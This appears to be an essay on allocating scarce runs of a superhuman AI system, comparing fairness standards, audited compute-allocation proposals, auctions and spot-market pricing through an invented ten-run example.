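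A developer that kept its newest system internal because of the danger would be restricting access rather than rationing compute. Outsiders would still have no runs on that system, and the developer would free the chips that would have served them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

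Some people Mills spoke to favour a middle course, in which the models stay within the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. The companies' staff would then choose which fields to serve and, in effect, whose questions to answer. In a small existing example, Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a mathematician outside Anthropic could not have bought the same run.

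### Serving customers to slow research down

Dean and Larsen want developers to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They aim to slow AI development, but the change would also ease rationing. In their second invented example, capabilities research falls to 19% of compute and customers get 51%. If customers' runs rose in proportion, the provider in the ten-run example could offer almost 27 runs instead of ten, enough for every request.

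The blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In the post's first example, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, counting the customer traffic that feeds back into training, so a 15% cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. A developer whose total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, would return to the original amount of capabilities compute in about 13 months.

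A weakness of a cap set as a percentage is that it lets research grow with the developer's total compute, and revenue from the extra customers would help pay for that growth. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it was trained. Customers could then have the newest system before the developer's own researchers, who usually get it first.

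Developers are unlikely to do any of this alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joins. Each company would also want proof that its competitors were complying. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers audited figures on compute use essential to nearly every such proposal.

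### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor would need a record of all the computing a company does, not just the part it describes as research. Dean and Larsen propose that the company log each job's chip-hours, chip type and time, and the person or account responsible. For inference, the log would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would include transcripts only where the company is allowed to keep them, which matters to customers with confidential work.

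The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle. The auditor could compare the total with rental contracts and electricity use. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's capacity show that outsiders can already do a rough version of this.

Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more able. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work because they consider missing real capabilities work the worse error. An auditor checking only rationing could mostly avoid this problem, because it is much easier to tell whether a job served an outside customer than to determine the purpose of research.

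Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had a strong incentive to mislead. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that gives customers 19% of its compute from one that gives them 51%.

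To be useful for rationing, the published figures would also have to be broken down by model, which the proposal doesn't ask for. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report that half its compute served customers when those customers all used last year's system. The proposed logs would already record which model handled each request, so an auditor could work out who was using the newest one.

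## What would count as a fair division

Outsiders could use audited figures to see who received a developer's runs. They would also need a standard of fairness to judge whether those were the right people. Four common standards are greatest total benefit, priority to the worst off, equal treatment of equal claims, and freedom from envy.

### Benefit, priority and envy

Under the standard of greatest total benefit, each run goes where it does the most good, no matter who receives it. In the ten-run example, that means the $900m split between the drug company and the health ministry.

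Giving priority to the worst off means counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone who has less. Suppose only five runs existed. The drug company would win on total benefit, with $100m a run against the ministry's $80m, but the ministry would win if benefits to its people counted more than 1.25 times as much. With ten runs, a weight that small would change nothing, because both claimants get all the runs they want. Benefits to the public applicants, at $10m a run, would have to count more than ten times as much to displace the drug company.

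Part of any such weight may only correct for measuring benefits in dollars. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar does as much good for someone living on $2,000 a year as $25 does for someone living on $50,000. A total measured in well-being could then favour the ministry over the drug company even without giving the people the ministry serves extra priority for being poor.

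A division is free from envy if no claimant would rather have another's share than its own. Giving each claimant 2.5 runs passes this test. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, built a theory of equality around the test, in which castaways bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. The equal budgets are essential. If the provider sold runs at $10m each, the ministry, which would pay only $2m for a run, would rather keep its $10m, so in a narrow sense it would not envy the buyers. But it bids so little partly because it is poor, and it would gladly trade places with the trading firm if it also got the firm's wealth.

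Libertarians reject standards of this kind because they think pursuing any set pattern of distribution conflicts with liberty or self-ownership, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains. On this view, a developer that acquired its chips honestly may sell runs to anyone it likes. This is a reason not to force the developer to share, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to divide its runs fairly.

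### Claims and their strength

Equal treatment requires a way to tell when two claims are equal. The philosopher John Broome distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because the allocator owes it to them, from other reasons, such as the good results of giving it to them. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and that if the good is indivisible, a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims should decide who gets it.

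If the four claims in the ten-run example are equally strong, each claimant gets 2.5 runs and the total benefit is $487.5m. An allocator might instead rate the ministry's claim at 4, the drug company's at 3, the public applicants' at 2 and the trading firm's at 1. They would then get four, three, two and one runs respectively, for a total benefit of $645m, which is $255m less than the maximum.

These ratings depend heavily on who has a claim. Most of the benefit from the drug company's runs goes to patients, who have not applied for compute, and the provider probably owes the company itself very little. If only applicants have claims, the company has a weak one, however many people its medicine would save. If patients have claims too, the company is in effect applying on their behalf, and its claim may be as strong as the ministry's.

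Claims also differ in size. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* criticises an alternative to Broome's theory for treating claims as amounts and ignoring their strength. Amount and strength both matter if the public pool consists of five people who want one run each. Splitting the ten runs equally among the eight applicants would give each 1.25 runs. The five individuals need only one each, which leaves five runs for the three organisations to share. If the allocator instead divides the runs in proportion to the amounts requested, everyone gets half of what they asked for, and each organisation gets 2.5 runs.

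However, dividing runs in proportion to the amounts requested rewards exaggeration. If the trading firm asked for 15 runs instead of five, requests would total 30 and everyone would get a third of what they asked for. The firm's share would double to five runs.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, object that the weights for Broome's lotteries are almost impossible to calculate. The same difficulty affects shares, since nobody can show that the ministry's claim is exactly four times as strong as the trading firm's. A rough ranking is still useful, because an allocator who is sure only that the ministry's claim is stronger can rule out giving the firm more runs.

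A more basic limitation is that Broome's notion of fairness is comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that candidates with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. A provider that left all ten runs unused would meet this standard. Broome's account therefore needs a separate reason to use the runs at all, such as the good they do. Some later philosophers would include that reason in fairness itself by also considering how fully each claim is satisfied.

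### Whether runs are like food and medicine

Broome's formula applies to any good. The economist James Tobin thought that some goods should be shared more equally than income, which he called "specific egalitarianism" in 1970. He observed that many people accept unequal incomes but want everyone to have adequate food, medical care and housing (Currie and Gahvari 2008, *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*). Tobin also favoured cash payments to the poor, and wanted equal distribution outside the market only for "commodities essential to life and citizenship" (Dimand 2003, *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*).

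A run is not obviously an essential good in Tobin's sense. A patient needs the medicine, not the run that discovered it, and dividing runs equally would do little for patients who could not afford the medicine. Tobin's argument fits better where the answer is itself the essential service, such as a diagnosis or a legal defence. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, includes legal aid and medical assistance among "natural right goods". A defendant facing a superhuman prosecutor would have a strong case for equal help.

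Weitzman also reports Tobin's point that the choice between prices and quotas depends on how easily supply can grow. Equal sharing does not shrink a fixed stock, but if firms could make more of a good, holding down its price discourages them from doing so. Tobin's case for equal shares is therefore strongest in the first months of a new system, before developers can add many chips.

Many economists would rather give poor claimants money. Currie and Gahvari give the usual reason, which is that cash is at least as useful to recipients because they can spend it on the good or on something else, whereas they have fewer options if they receive a good they cannot resell. *The Economics of Vouchers* adds that a voucher is as good as cash if recipients would have bought the same things anyway, which is more likely when the voucher is small relative to their other resources. Almost no one would meet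 that condition for a multimillion-dollar run.

The ministry's case shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose runs sell for $20m each. Five runs would cost $100m, but the ministry would pay only $10m for them, so it would presumably prefer the money, perhaps to spend on clinics. If the trading firm bought the five runs instead, their social benefit would fall from $400m to $25m. Society would still gain if the clinics produced more than $375m of benefit, or $3.75 for every dollar spent. Some health programmes in poor countries may well achieve that.

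But the ministry gains nothing from the cash argument if the provider keeps the proceeds of the sale. Weitzman points out that the compensation assumed in such arguments is almost never paid, and that what happens to the revenue from a sale may matter more than anything else. The ministry's own preference is also an incomplete guide, because a disease-control plan may protect neighbouring countries that have no say in how the ministry spends the money.

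Weitzman also compared selling a fixed supply with giving everyone the same ration. The measure of failure is the average squared gap between what people get and what they would buy if incomes were equal. By that measure,

advantage of selling = V(need) − B² × p² × V(λ)

where V is the variance, or spread, across people, p is the clearing price, B is how strongly demand responds to price, and λ is the value of an extra dollar to each buyer. Selling does better when needs vary widely, and equal rations do better when incomes do. The formula assumes that need and income are unrelated.

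If the ideal in the ten-run example is five runs each for the drug company and the ministry, equal shares miss it by 2.5 runs for every claimant, an average squared gap of 6.25. A sale gives five runs each to the trading firm and the drug company, which misses the ideal by five runs for two claimants, an average squared gap of 12.5. Equal shares are closer to the ideal but produce less benefit, $487.5m against $525m for the sale. Both methods give the drug company and the ministry five runs in total. The sale produces more benefit mainly because it gives all five to the drug company, whose runs are worth slightly more than the ministry's.

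### Keeping wealth out of other spheres

The political theorist Michael Walzer thinks a society's shared understandings place different goods in different "spheres", each with its own principle of fair distribution, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Medicine, for example, should be distributed according to need, and luxuries through the market. Some people may have far more than others within a sphere, provided they cannot turn this into an advantage everywhere else, so a rich person may own a yacht but may not buy votes. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets Walzer's goal as equal freedom from domination.

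Access to a superhuman system does not belong to any one sphere, because the same system could plan a trade, argue a lawsuit, run an election campaign or design a drug. Like money, it could give a buyer an advantage in several spheres at once, so Walzer's concern applies especially strongly. His method is harder to apply, because people have not had time to form a shared understanding of what such a system is for. An allocator could get around this by sorting runs by use, with separate pools for medicine, law and commerce.

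Arya and Malhotra (2025), in *Spheres of Exchange*, modelled a barrier of this kind. In their economy, landowners have grain, traders have silver, and labourers have only their time to sell. If silver can buy grain, the price of grain is

bL + (1 + c)k

where b and c are the numbers of labourers and traders per landowner, L is the value of each person's time, and k is what anyone with enough money spends on grain. If silver cannot buy grain, traders can spend only L on it, and their equations give a lower price of k + (b + c)L. With one labourer and one trader per landowner, L = 1 and k = 2, the price falls from 5 to 4. Each labourer's share of the harvest rises from 20% to 25%.

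The model also allows people to trade freely within a sphere. Arya and Malhotra find that this can make the barrier work better than fixed rations when people want different essentials. They identify enforcement as the main challenge.

A medical pool would keep out the trading firm, but the drug company could still outbid the ministry, because it would pay 15 times as much per run. If the pool held seven runs and sold them to the highest bidders, the drug company would get five and the ministry two. The trading firm might also get in by presenting a question about drug-company shares as medical research.

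In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods and is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. If Waldron is right, an allocator should consider how a particular sale affects other people rather than decide whether runs are the kind of thing that money should buy. That seems more practical because runs have so many uses.

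### A mixed scheme from medicine

Hospitals have faced similar conflicts over organs and vaccines. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel assessed eight principles: a lottery, first come first served, sickest first, youngest first, saving the most lives, saving the most years of life, usefulness to others, and reward for past service. They did not consider ability to pay a plausible basis for allocating life-saving treatment.

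"Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" distinguishes insufficient principles, which overlook something relevant, from flawed ones, which let something irrelevant affect the result. An insufficient principle can be part of a good mixture, but any mixture that includes a flawed one is also flawed. The paper classes lotteries as insufficient and first come, first served as flawed, because the latter favours people who are rich, well informed or well connected.

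The "complete lives system" combines youngest-first priority, expected years of life, number of lives saved and a lottery. In public health emergencies, it also considers how useful people are. It gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, on the grounds that they have not yet had a full life and others have already invested in them.

Some principles for rationing medical care also apply to allocating runs. The expected benefit of an answer would replace expected years of life. The young are favoured because they have had less life so far, and the same reasoning would support favouring claimants who received few runs on earlier systems. The principle of favouring people who are useful to others would support giving priority to research that lets later runs use less compute. Persad and colleagues warn that this principle is open to abuse, and a developer could use it to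 justify keeping nearly all its compute for its own research.

Urgency probably deserves more weight for runs than for organs. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first partly because it assumes that doctors can save the other patients later, which is false if organs are always short. But the supply of runs could double within four months if costs fall quickly, and then the harm caused by waiting is what matters.

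Suppose only five runs are available at first, and whoever goes second must wait four months. Because an epidemic is spreading, the delay would halve the value of the ministry's runs. It would reduce the value of the drug company's runs by only a twentieth, since clinical trials take years anyway. Waiting would cost the ministry $40m a run and the company $5m, so the ministry should go first even though its runs are worth less.

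The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't fix how much weight each principle gets. Persad and colleagues call it a framework, not an algorithm, so whoever applies it has much left to decide. Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar criticised it in 2010, and in their reply, *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about whether to treat the sickest first. Persad and colleagues also think the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise any such scheme. A provider of runs could meet part of that condition by publishing the weight it gives each principle before it takes applications.

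### Answers that everyone can read

Like a donor heart, which can go to only one patient, a run can investigate only one question, but any number of people can read the answer. *Democracy and Markets* contrasts a piece of cake, which is gone once someone eats it, with a lighthouse, which serves everybody, and points out that society can provide many goods in either a private or a public form. An answer is one of these goods, because the provider can make publication a condition of the run.

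Publishing answers can also save compute. If two of the ministry's questions are the same as two of the drug company's, sharing the answers instead of keeping them private reduces the runs needed for all ten requests from ten to eight. The two runs saved could go to the public applicants and add $20m of benefit.

The main drawback of publishing answers is that it weakens the incentive to ask for them. The drug company might not pay $30m for a run, or fund clinical trials afterwards, if its competitors could use the answer immediately. Patents deal with part of this problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for disclosure, and a provider could also delay publication. Some answers would be too dangerous to publish at all.

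Publication would not make access fully equal either. A poor country may be unable to manufacture a medicine even with complete instructions, and the claimants who receive runs would still decide which diseases the system investigates.

### Answers that pay only because rivals lack them

The trading firm's strategy would lose most of its value if other traders could read it. If the firm's bid reflects its gain, each run costs other people $45m, and five would cost them $225m. A new medicine may also take sales from older ones, but its main benefit does not depend on anyone else's loss.

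If two rival firms received the same number of runs, their strategies might largely cancel out, and both firms would have used scarce compute to end up roughly where they began. Refusing runs to both would leave them about as well off and free the compute for other claimants. This leaves little force in the common objection that equality can favour taking something from the better off even when nobody gains.

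Legal disputes are harder to classify because two equally good superhuman lawyers might cancel out each other's advantage but could still help the judge reach a more accurate verdict. If one side already has such a lawyer, giving the other side one can prevent an unfair loss. In such cases, equal access may matter more than the total benefit from the compute.

An allocator could identify these uses by asking whether a claimant would still want the answer if everyone could read it. The trading firm would say no, but so might the drug company, which needs to recover the cost of its trials. It would be better to ask whether the answer would leave other people worse off overall than if nobody had asked, though claimants would have an obvious reason to say it wouldn't.

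### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the standards to the ten-run example. The result for strict priority assumes that the public applicants are worse off than the drug company's patients, and the result for weighted claims uses the invented ratings above.

| Standard | Trading firm | Drug company | Ministry | Public applicants | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $900m |
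| Strict priority to the worst off | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | $450m |
| Equal claims, or no envy over runs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $487.5m |
| Weighted claims | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | $645m |
| Equal claims without the trading firm | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | $633m |

Under every standard, the ministry gets at least a quarter of the runs and the trading firm gets at most a quarter. An allocator could therefore favour the ministry over the firm without first deciding which standard is right. Excluding the firm from an equal division is also fairly uncontroversial, and it raises the total by about $146m.

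The serious disagreement is over how to divide runs between the drug company and the public applicants, each of which gets anywhere from zero to five. It depends partly on who the company's patients are. If they are sicker or poorer than the applicants, strict priority also favours the company, and the total rises to $900m.

Publication could also narrow the gap. Suppose the public applicants publish their answers, and nine other groups each gain as much from them as the applicants do. Each of the public applicants' runs would then be worth $100m, the same as one of the drug company's. Giving five runs to the ministry and five to the public applicants would produce $900m, so strict priority would no longer reduce the total benefit.

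## Selling access by price

A provider that sells runs only has to find a price, without having to decide which standard of fairness is right or estimate how much good a run would do. It can post a fixed price, change the price as demand changes, or ask for bids.

### Posted prices and priority tiers

AI companies mostly post prices, which works well if they guess demand correctly. In the ten-run example, any price between $2m and $30m sells exactly ten runs, five each to the trading firm and the drug company. At $1m the health ministry would want five as well, and the provider would need some other rule to divide ten runs among 15 requests. At $40m only the trading firm would buy, and five runs would go unused. A provider launching a new system has no past sales from which to judge whether its price is too low or too high.

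Most large providers also sell speed, usually in two or three fixed-price tiers. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, collected the tiers listed on one large service that routes requests to many providers. At the end of October 2026, the median priority tier cost twice the standard price. The median flex tier, which may be slow or unavailable at busy times, cost half the standard price, as did the median batch tier, which can take up to a day. Providers keep these ratios the same whether their chips are idle or fully used, and they use usage limits and queues when too many requests arrive.

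### Auctioning the ten runs

A provider that can't guess the right price can hold an auction. In one common design, each claimant submits a sealed bid for every run it wants, the ten highest bids win, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each run. If the claimants bid what the runs are worth to them, the trading firm's five bids of $50m and the drug company's five bids of $30m win. The highest losing bid is the ministry's $2m, so each winner pays $10m for its five runs. The provider collects $20m, and the social benefit is $525m.

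Neither winner could gain by bidding less than its true value, because its own bids don't set the price. With this design, a bidder that wants many units can sometimes lower the price by asking for fewer, but here a winner would have to give up all five of its runs to bring the price down to the public applicants' $0.1m.

The winners would pay up to $400m in total for their runs, more than the recipients would pay under any other division. But this division produces $375m less social benefit than the most socially beneficial one would.

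The auction charges the trading firm for the loss it causes to another bidder. If the firm had not bid, the ministry would have won five runs that it valued at $10m in its bid, so the firm pays $10m. But the ministry would have used those runs to produce $400m of social benefit. The firm pays only one-fortieth of that because the auction measures the loss by what the ministry could afford to bid.

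The provider could also sell the same runs to the same buyers at a posted price just under $30m, which would bring in almost $300m instead of $20m. The higher price would make more money available to help those who don't get a run.

### An auction for earlier service

In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed an auction in which users bid for earlier service when a server has more requests waiting than it can start at once.

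Serving the highest bids first can waste compute, because some requests take less compute when served together. A model has to process the text of a request before answering it. If several requests begin with the same long document, the server can process the document once and reuse the result from memory. But the memory is small, and an unrelated request served in between may push the result out, forcing the server to process the document again.

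The server therefore sorts the waiting requests into groups that begin with the same text, then into smaller groups within those. It may choose the order of the groups but may not split them. Each bidder states how much it would be worth to move their request from the back of the batch to the front. A request placed ahead of half the others is assumed to receive half that value.

Suppose four users each have one request waiting. Three requests share a document and have bids of $8, $1 and $0. The fourth, from a law firm, shares nothing with them and has a bid of $4. Being served first is worth the whole bid, being served second is worth two-thirds of it, third one-third and last nothing.

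The server puts the group with the highest average bid first. The three document requests average $3, so the law firm's request goes ahead of them, even though one of them carries a bid twice as high. This order is worth $9.67 to the users in total, and the reverse order is worth $8.67. The average is the right measure because a large group makes more people wait. In general, group c should go before group d if

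F(c) / N(c) ≥ F(d) / N(d)

where F is the sum of a group's bids and N is the number of requests in it. The server applies the same test inside each group until it has ordered every request.

Each user then pays the loss that its bid imposes on the others. If the law firm had bid nothing, the document group would have gone first and received $8.67 of value. It receives $5.67 instead, so the law firm pays $3. The user who bid $8 pays 33 cents for pushing the $1 request back one place. The other two pay nothing.

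Under this payment rule, bidders do best within a batch by bidding what a place is worth to them. The law firm gets first place with any bid above $3 and pays $3 regardless of how much it bids. Bidding $4 would lose the firm $1 if first place were worth only $2 to it, while bidding $2 would forgo a $1 gain if first place were worth $4.

Harris and colleagues tested the design on a single Nvidia H100 chip running a 32-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 requests in the queue. Compared with an order that kept the groups together but ignored bids, the auction raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% when each request's value was independent of the others. The gain reached 100% when one group contained all the positive bids. The average wait for the first word of an answer barely changed.

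The auction achieved about 80% of the value that bidders would have gotten if it had taken the highest bids first, regardless of groups. But that order would have slowed everyone down. In a test with long shared documents, it raised the average wait from 46 seconds to 559.

The experiment is good evidence that a server can run such an auction without losing speed, but much weaker evidence about what real users would gain, because Harris and colleagues generated the values artificially and assumed that everyone bid truthfully. The gain also depends on a long queue, and was only 1% in batches of 32 requests. When requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up, filling batches of 512 rather than 64 added more than four and a half minutes to the average wait. The design also doesn't prevent users from colluding to keep payments low.

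Limited budgets are also a problem, because a user with many requests may run out of money by bidding truthfully every time. Harris and colleagues therefore built a bidding program that scales down all of a user's bids when spending is too high. When half the users bid through this program and the other half bid their full values, total value fell by about 10%. This happened because a user short of money bids a smaller fraction of what a request is worth, and can end up behind someone with a less valuable request and a larger budget. Budgets differed only moderately in the experiment, and the distortion would be far larger between a trading firm and a health ministry.

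Everyone in one of these batches gets an answer within minutes. But if each superhuman run takes days and new high bids keep arriving, a low bidder might never reach the front, so an auction for those runs would have to do more than set the order.

### Spot markets

In a spot market, the provider changes the price as capacity becomes scarcer or more plentiful. Cloud companies have sold idle computers this way since 2009. Zhu models the same idea for inference, with an interactive service at a fixed price and a cheaper service for work that can wait until a deadline.

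Providers have capacity to sell this way because they build for the busiest hour. On one public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A provider with just enough chips for that peak would use 69% of them on average.

Zhu's pricing rule is

spot price = ½ × (interactive price + C)

where C is the cost of the cheapest capacity available before the deadline, including the value of any other work it displaces. Suppose the interactive price is $40 per million tokens. With idle chips, C is close to zero and the spot price is $20, the same as today's half-price discounts. If the chips are busy and C rises to $16, the spot price is $28. A fixed discount therefore costs the provider little on a quiet night, but at busy times it sells scarce capacity too cheaply and has to turn buyers away by some other means.

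A longer deadline lowers the price at busy times, because the provider can do the work later. Higher demand for one model also raises the prices of other models that share its chips. In Zhu's calculations for a peak hour, raising interactive demand for the largest model by half increased the spot prices of the two smaller models by 31%.

Zhu simulated a week on 512 chips, including a surge after a model launch and a grid request to use less power. Varying prices and moving chips between models together raised profit by 7.4% compared with fixed half-price discounts. Spot buyers' surplus, the value they received minus what they paid, rose by 6.5%. The average wait grew from 11 minutes to 15, well within the two-hour deadline.

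Changing prices produced nearly all of the 2.5% gain on ordinary days, but the 38.4% gain on the day of the launch came from moving chips to the model that people wanted. Changing prices alone did not help the provider serve more interactive requests during the surge than it did with fixed prices. One would expect a similar surge when a superhuman system first appears.

The simulation uses a measured daily pattern of demand, but its fleet, prices and emergencies are invented. It also assumes that buyers don't delay requests until the price falls, which AI agents could easily do.

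The "½" in the formula comes from market power. The provider in Zhu's model is the only seller of its spare capacity, and it sets the price that maximises profit, assuming that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and the interactive price. If the spot price is $20, it turns away a user who would pay $15, even when chips are idle and serving that user would cost almost nothing. On a competitive exchange, the same provider would charge C. With a single seller, some people go without access because a higher price is more profitable, so adding chips would not necessarily help them.

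### When the highest bidder should win

The efficiency argument for selling runs is that price sorts requests without anyone having to judge them. A drug company, for example, knows more about its research than the provider does, and having to pay for each run gives it a reason not to exaggerate its claims or waste runs. This argument is strong for most goods. It shows that the highest bidder should win if buyers know roughly what they are buying, bear the effects of using it, and value a dollar about equally.

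Buyers would often not know what a run was worth until it had finished. This affects every rationing rule that relies on information from claimants, but in an auction it also means that if several firms make honest but uncertain estimates of the same opportunity, the one that overestimates most will tend to win. Over repeated sales, buyers would learn from earlier runs and make smaller errors, though each new system would bring new uncertainty.

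The effects on other people are a larger problem. The trading firm would pay ten times the social benefit of its runs, while the drug company would pay less than a third of the social benefit of its own. Economists usually recommend charging buyers for the harm they cause. Each of the trading firm's runs costs other people $45m, and charging the firm that amount would lower its maximum bid to $5m. That would still beat the ministry's $2m, so the result would not change.

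Correcting only the ministry's budget reduces the total benefit. Suppose a donor gives the ministry enough money to bid $31m a run. The ministry then outbids the drug company, which bids $30m, and takes five runs from it. The trading firm, which bids $50m, keeps its runs. The total benefit falls from $525m to $425m, and the price rises to $30m.

With both corrections in place, the ministry needs to bid only slightly more than $5m to displace the trading firm, and the total benefit reaches $900m. But the people who set the charge and fund the ministry have to know how much harm the firm's runs would do and whether the ministry's runs are worth funding. Selling by price was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A provider could instead set prices by rough category, such as a surcharge for financial trading and a discount for public health, and accept that some buyers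 would disguise their purpose.

### Unequal budgets

Weitzman, whose formula favours selling when needs vary widely and equal rations when incomes do, also put it in a form that an allocator could measure:

advantage of selling = 2 × (variance of demand among people with the same income) − (variance of demand among everyone)

with both variances taken at the clearing price.

Suppose hospitals bid for runs, and the variance in the number they would buy is 10. If the variance among hospitals with the same budget is 4, needs account for 4 and budgets for the other 6. The formula gives −2, so equal rations would match runs to needs better than selling would. If the variance among hospitals with the same budget is 7, the formula gives 4, and selling would do better. A provider could estimate these variances from ordinary sales records if it roughly knew its customers' budgets.

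Weitzman adds that a higher clearing price favours rationing, other things being equal. In his formula, the effect of unequal incomes grows with the square of the price if demand stays equally sensitive to price. Almost everybody can afford a small charge for a chatbot, so purchases mostly reflect how much people want to use it. At a price of several million dollars, purchases reflect wealth much more. Selling access therefore suits everyday inference better than it suits the first superhuman runs.

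Equal rations are not the only alternative to the clearing price. In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) studied how someone who controls a single market should run it when buyers and sellers differ in how much they need money. They found that the competitive price is not always best. If one side of the market is poorer, it can be better to charge buyers more than sellers receive and pay the difference to everyone on the poorer side. Price controls can also help when people's choices in the market reveal who is poor.

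However, controls are a clumsy way to help poor buyers, because the poorest people often buy nothing at any price the seller would offer. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of taxi-style services, where cheaper rides mostly help the wealthier people who ride often. The 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets* concluded that limiting buyers to a cheap, rationed supply was never the best policy if the organiser could pay people money directly, but that it could be if the organiser could not.

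Their draft also describes a menu that lets buyers choose between paying a high price for a guaranteed purchase and a low price for a chance of one. In the ten-run example, the provider might sell five guaranteed runs at $20m each and draw lots for the other five at $1m each. The trading firm would take the guarantee rather than risk losing a run worth $50m to it. The drug company would prefer a 50% chance of a run at $1m to a guaranteed run at $20m, so it would join the ministry in the draw.

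| Method | Trading firm | Drug company | Ministry | Public applicants | Revenue | Social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction at the highest losing bid | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $20m | $525m |
| Posted price just under $30m | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $300m | $525m |
| Posted price of $1m, with a draw | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | $10m | $617m |
| Five guaranteed at $20m, five drawn at $1m | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | $105m | $475m |

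The figures for the draws are averages. The menu gets the ministry some runs and raises a good deal of money, but the total benefit falls because the ministry's runs come from the drug company while the trading firm keeps all five of its own. The flat price of $1m does better than the auction by $92m because it takes runs from both of the auction's winners, and the ministry's runs are worth much more than the trading firm's. This advantage depends on nobody inflating its requests or reselling its runs. For example, the trading firm would pay the ministry $10m for a run that cost the ministry $1m.

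Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, give clearer conditions for when an allocator should charge less than the clearing price. Low willingness to pay has to be a good sign of need, which is more likely when the good is expensive and essential and the allocator can't observe incomes directly. If willingness to pay mostly reflects taste, or the allocator can already see who is poor, the clearing price usually works better within each group.

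Akbarpour and colleagues' conclusion also depends on what the allocator does with the revenue. They expect a dollar raised from a company to be worth far more than a dollar left with it, provided the allocator spends the money on something valuable. They therefore favour charging companies market prices.

The ten-run example shows how much this depends on the amount raised. The auction's division is worth $375m less than the best one. Making up the difference with $20m of revenue would require each dollar to do $18.75 more good than if the buyers had kept it. With $300m, each dollar would have to do only $1.25 more good. A well-run health programme might achieve $1.25, but hardly any would achieve $18.75. Selling to companies at a high price and spending the proceeds on people who were outbid is therefore a serious alternative to giving those people runs, but the case for selling at a low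 price is much weaker.

This plan needs somebody to commit the money. A private developer might owe it to investors or spend it on chips for its own research. A government that received the money could do better, but many economists would ask why it should interfere with the price at all when it can tax the rich instead. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) addresses this question. Under the standard theorem, income tax alone is enough if people differ only in how much they can earn and their preferences meet a technical condition.

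Claimants for superhuman runs would differ in much more than earning power. One country may face an epidemic, for example, while another does not. And no government can tax a trading firm in New York on behalf of every poor country's health ministry, so the tax argument is weakest for the claimants who would lose most in a worldwide sale.

### Whether ordinary users would be priced out

Until recently, anyone could have the best AI assistance on sale for about a dollar a day, so rich and poor people used much the same AI. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a person on the street drink the same Coca-Cola, and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". Ord thought inference scaling would end this equality, since a user who pays for more compute gets a better answer. In early 2025 OpenAI was already charging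 ten times as much for access to the version that used the most compute.

In *More open questions*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether ordinary people would "basically get priced out of the benefits of AI". As models improve, the same chip can do more valuable work, and anyone who wants to use it for something else has to match that value. Helping ordinary people understand the world or entertaining them may not be the most profitable use of compute. Patel also asked how some form of universal basic income or redistribution of compute would work in practice if people were priced out.

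So far, higher chip rents have not made everyday AI more expensive, partly because each chip now does more useful work, and small models keep improving. Most people will therefore probably still be able to afford an AI that is good by today's standards. They are much more likely to be priced out of long runs on the newest system, where they would compete with buyers who expect to make millions from the answer and could spend their gains on the next bid.

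The usual reply is that high prices lead to lower ones, because the revenue pays for more capacity. Ord described a version of this loop, in which a developer whose system costs less than human labour uses its profits to rent chips and run more copies. Much of this is true, since developers could not have built their present capacity without paying customers, and a provider forced to sell runs for almost nothing would have less money to expand.

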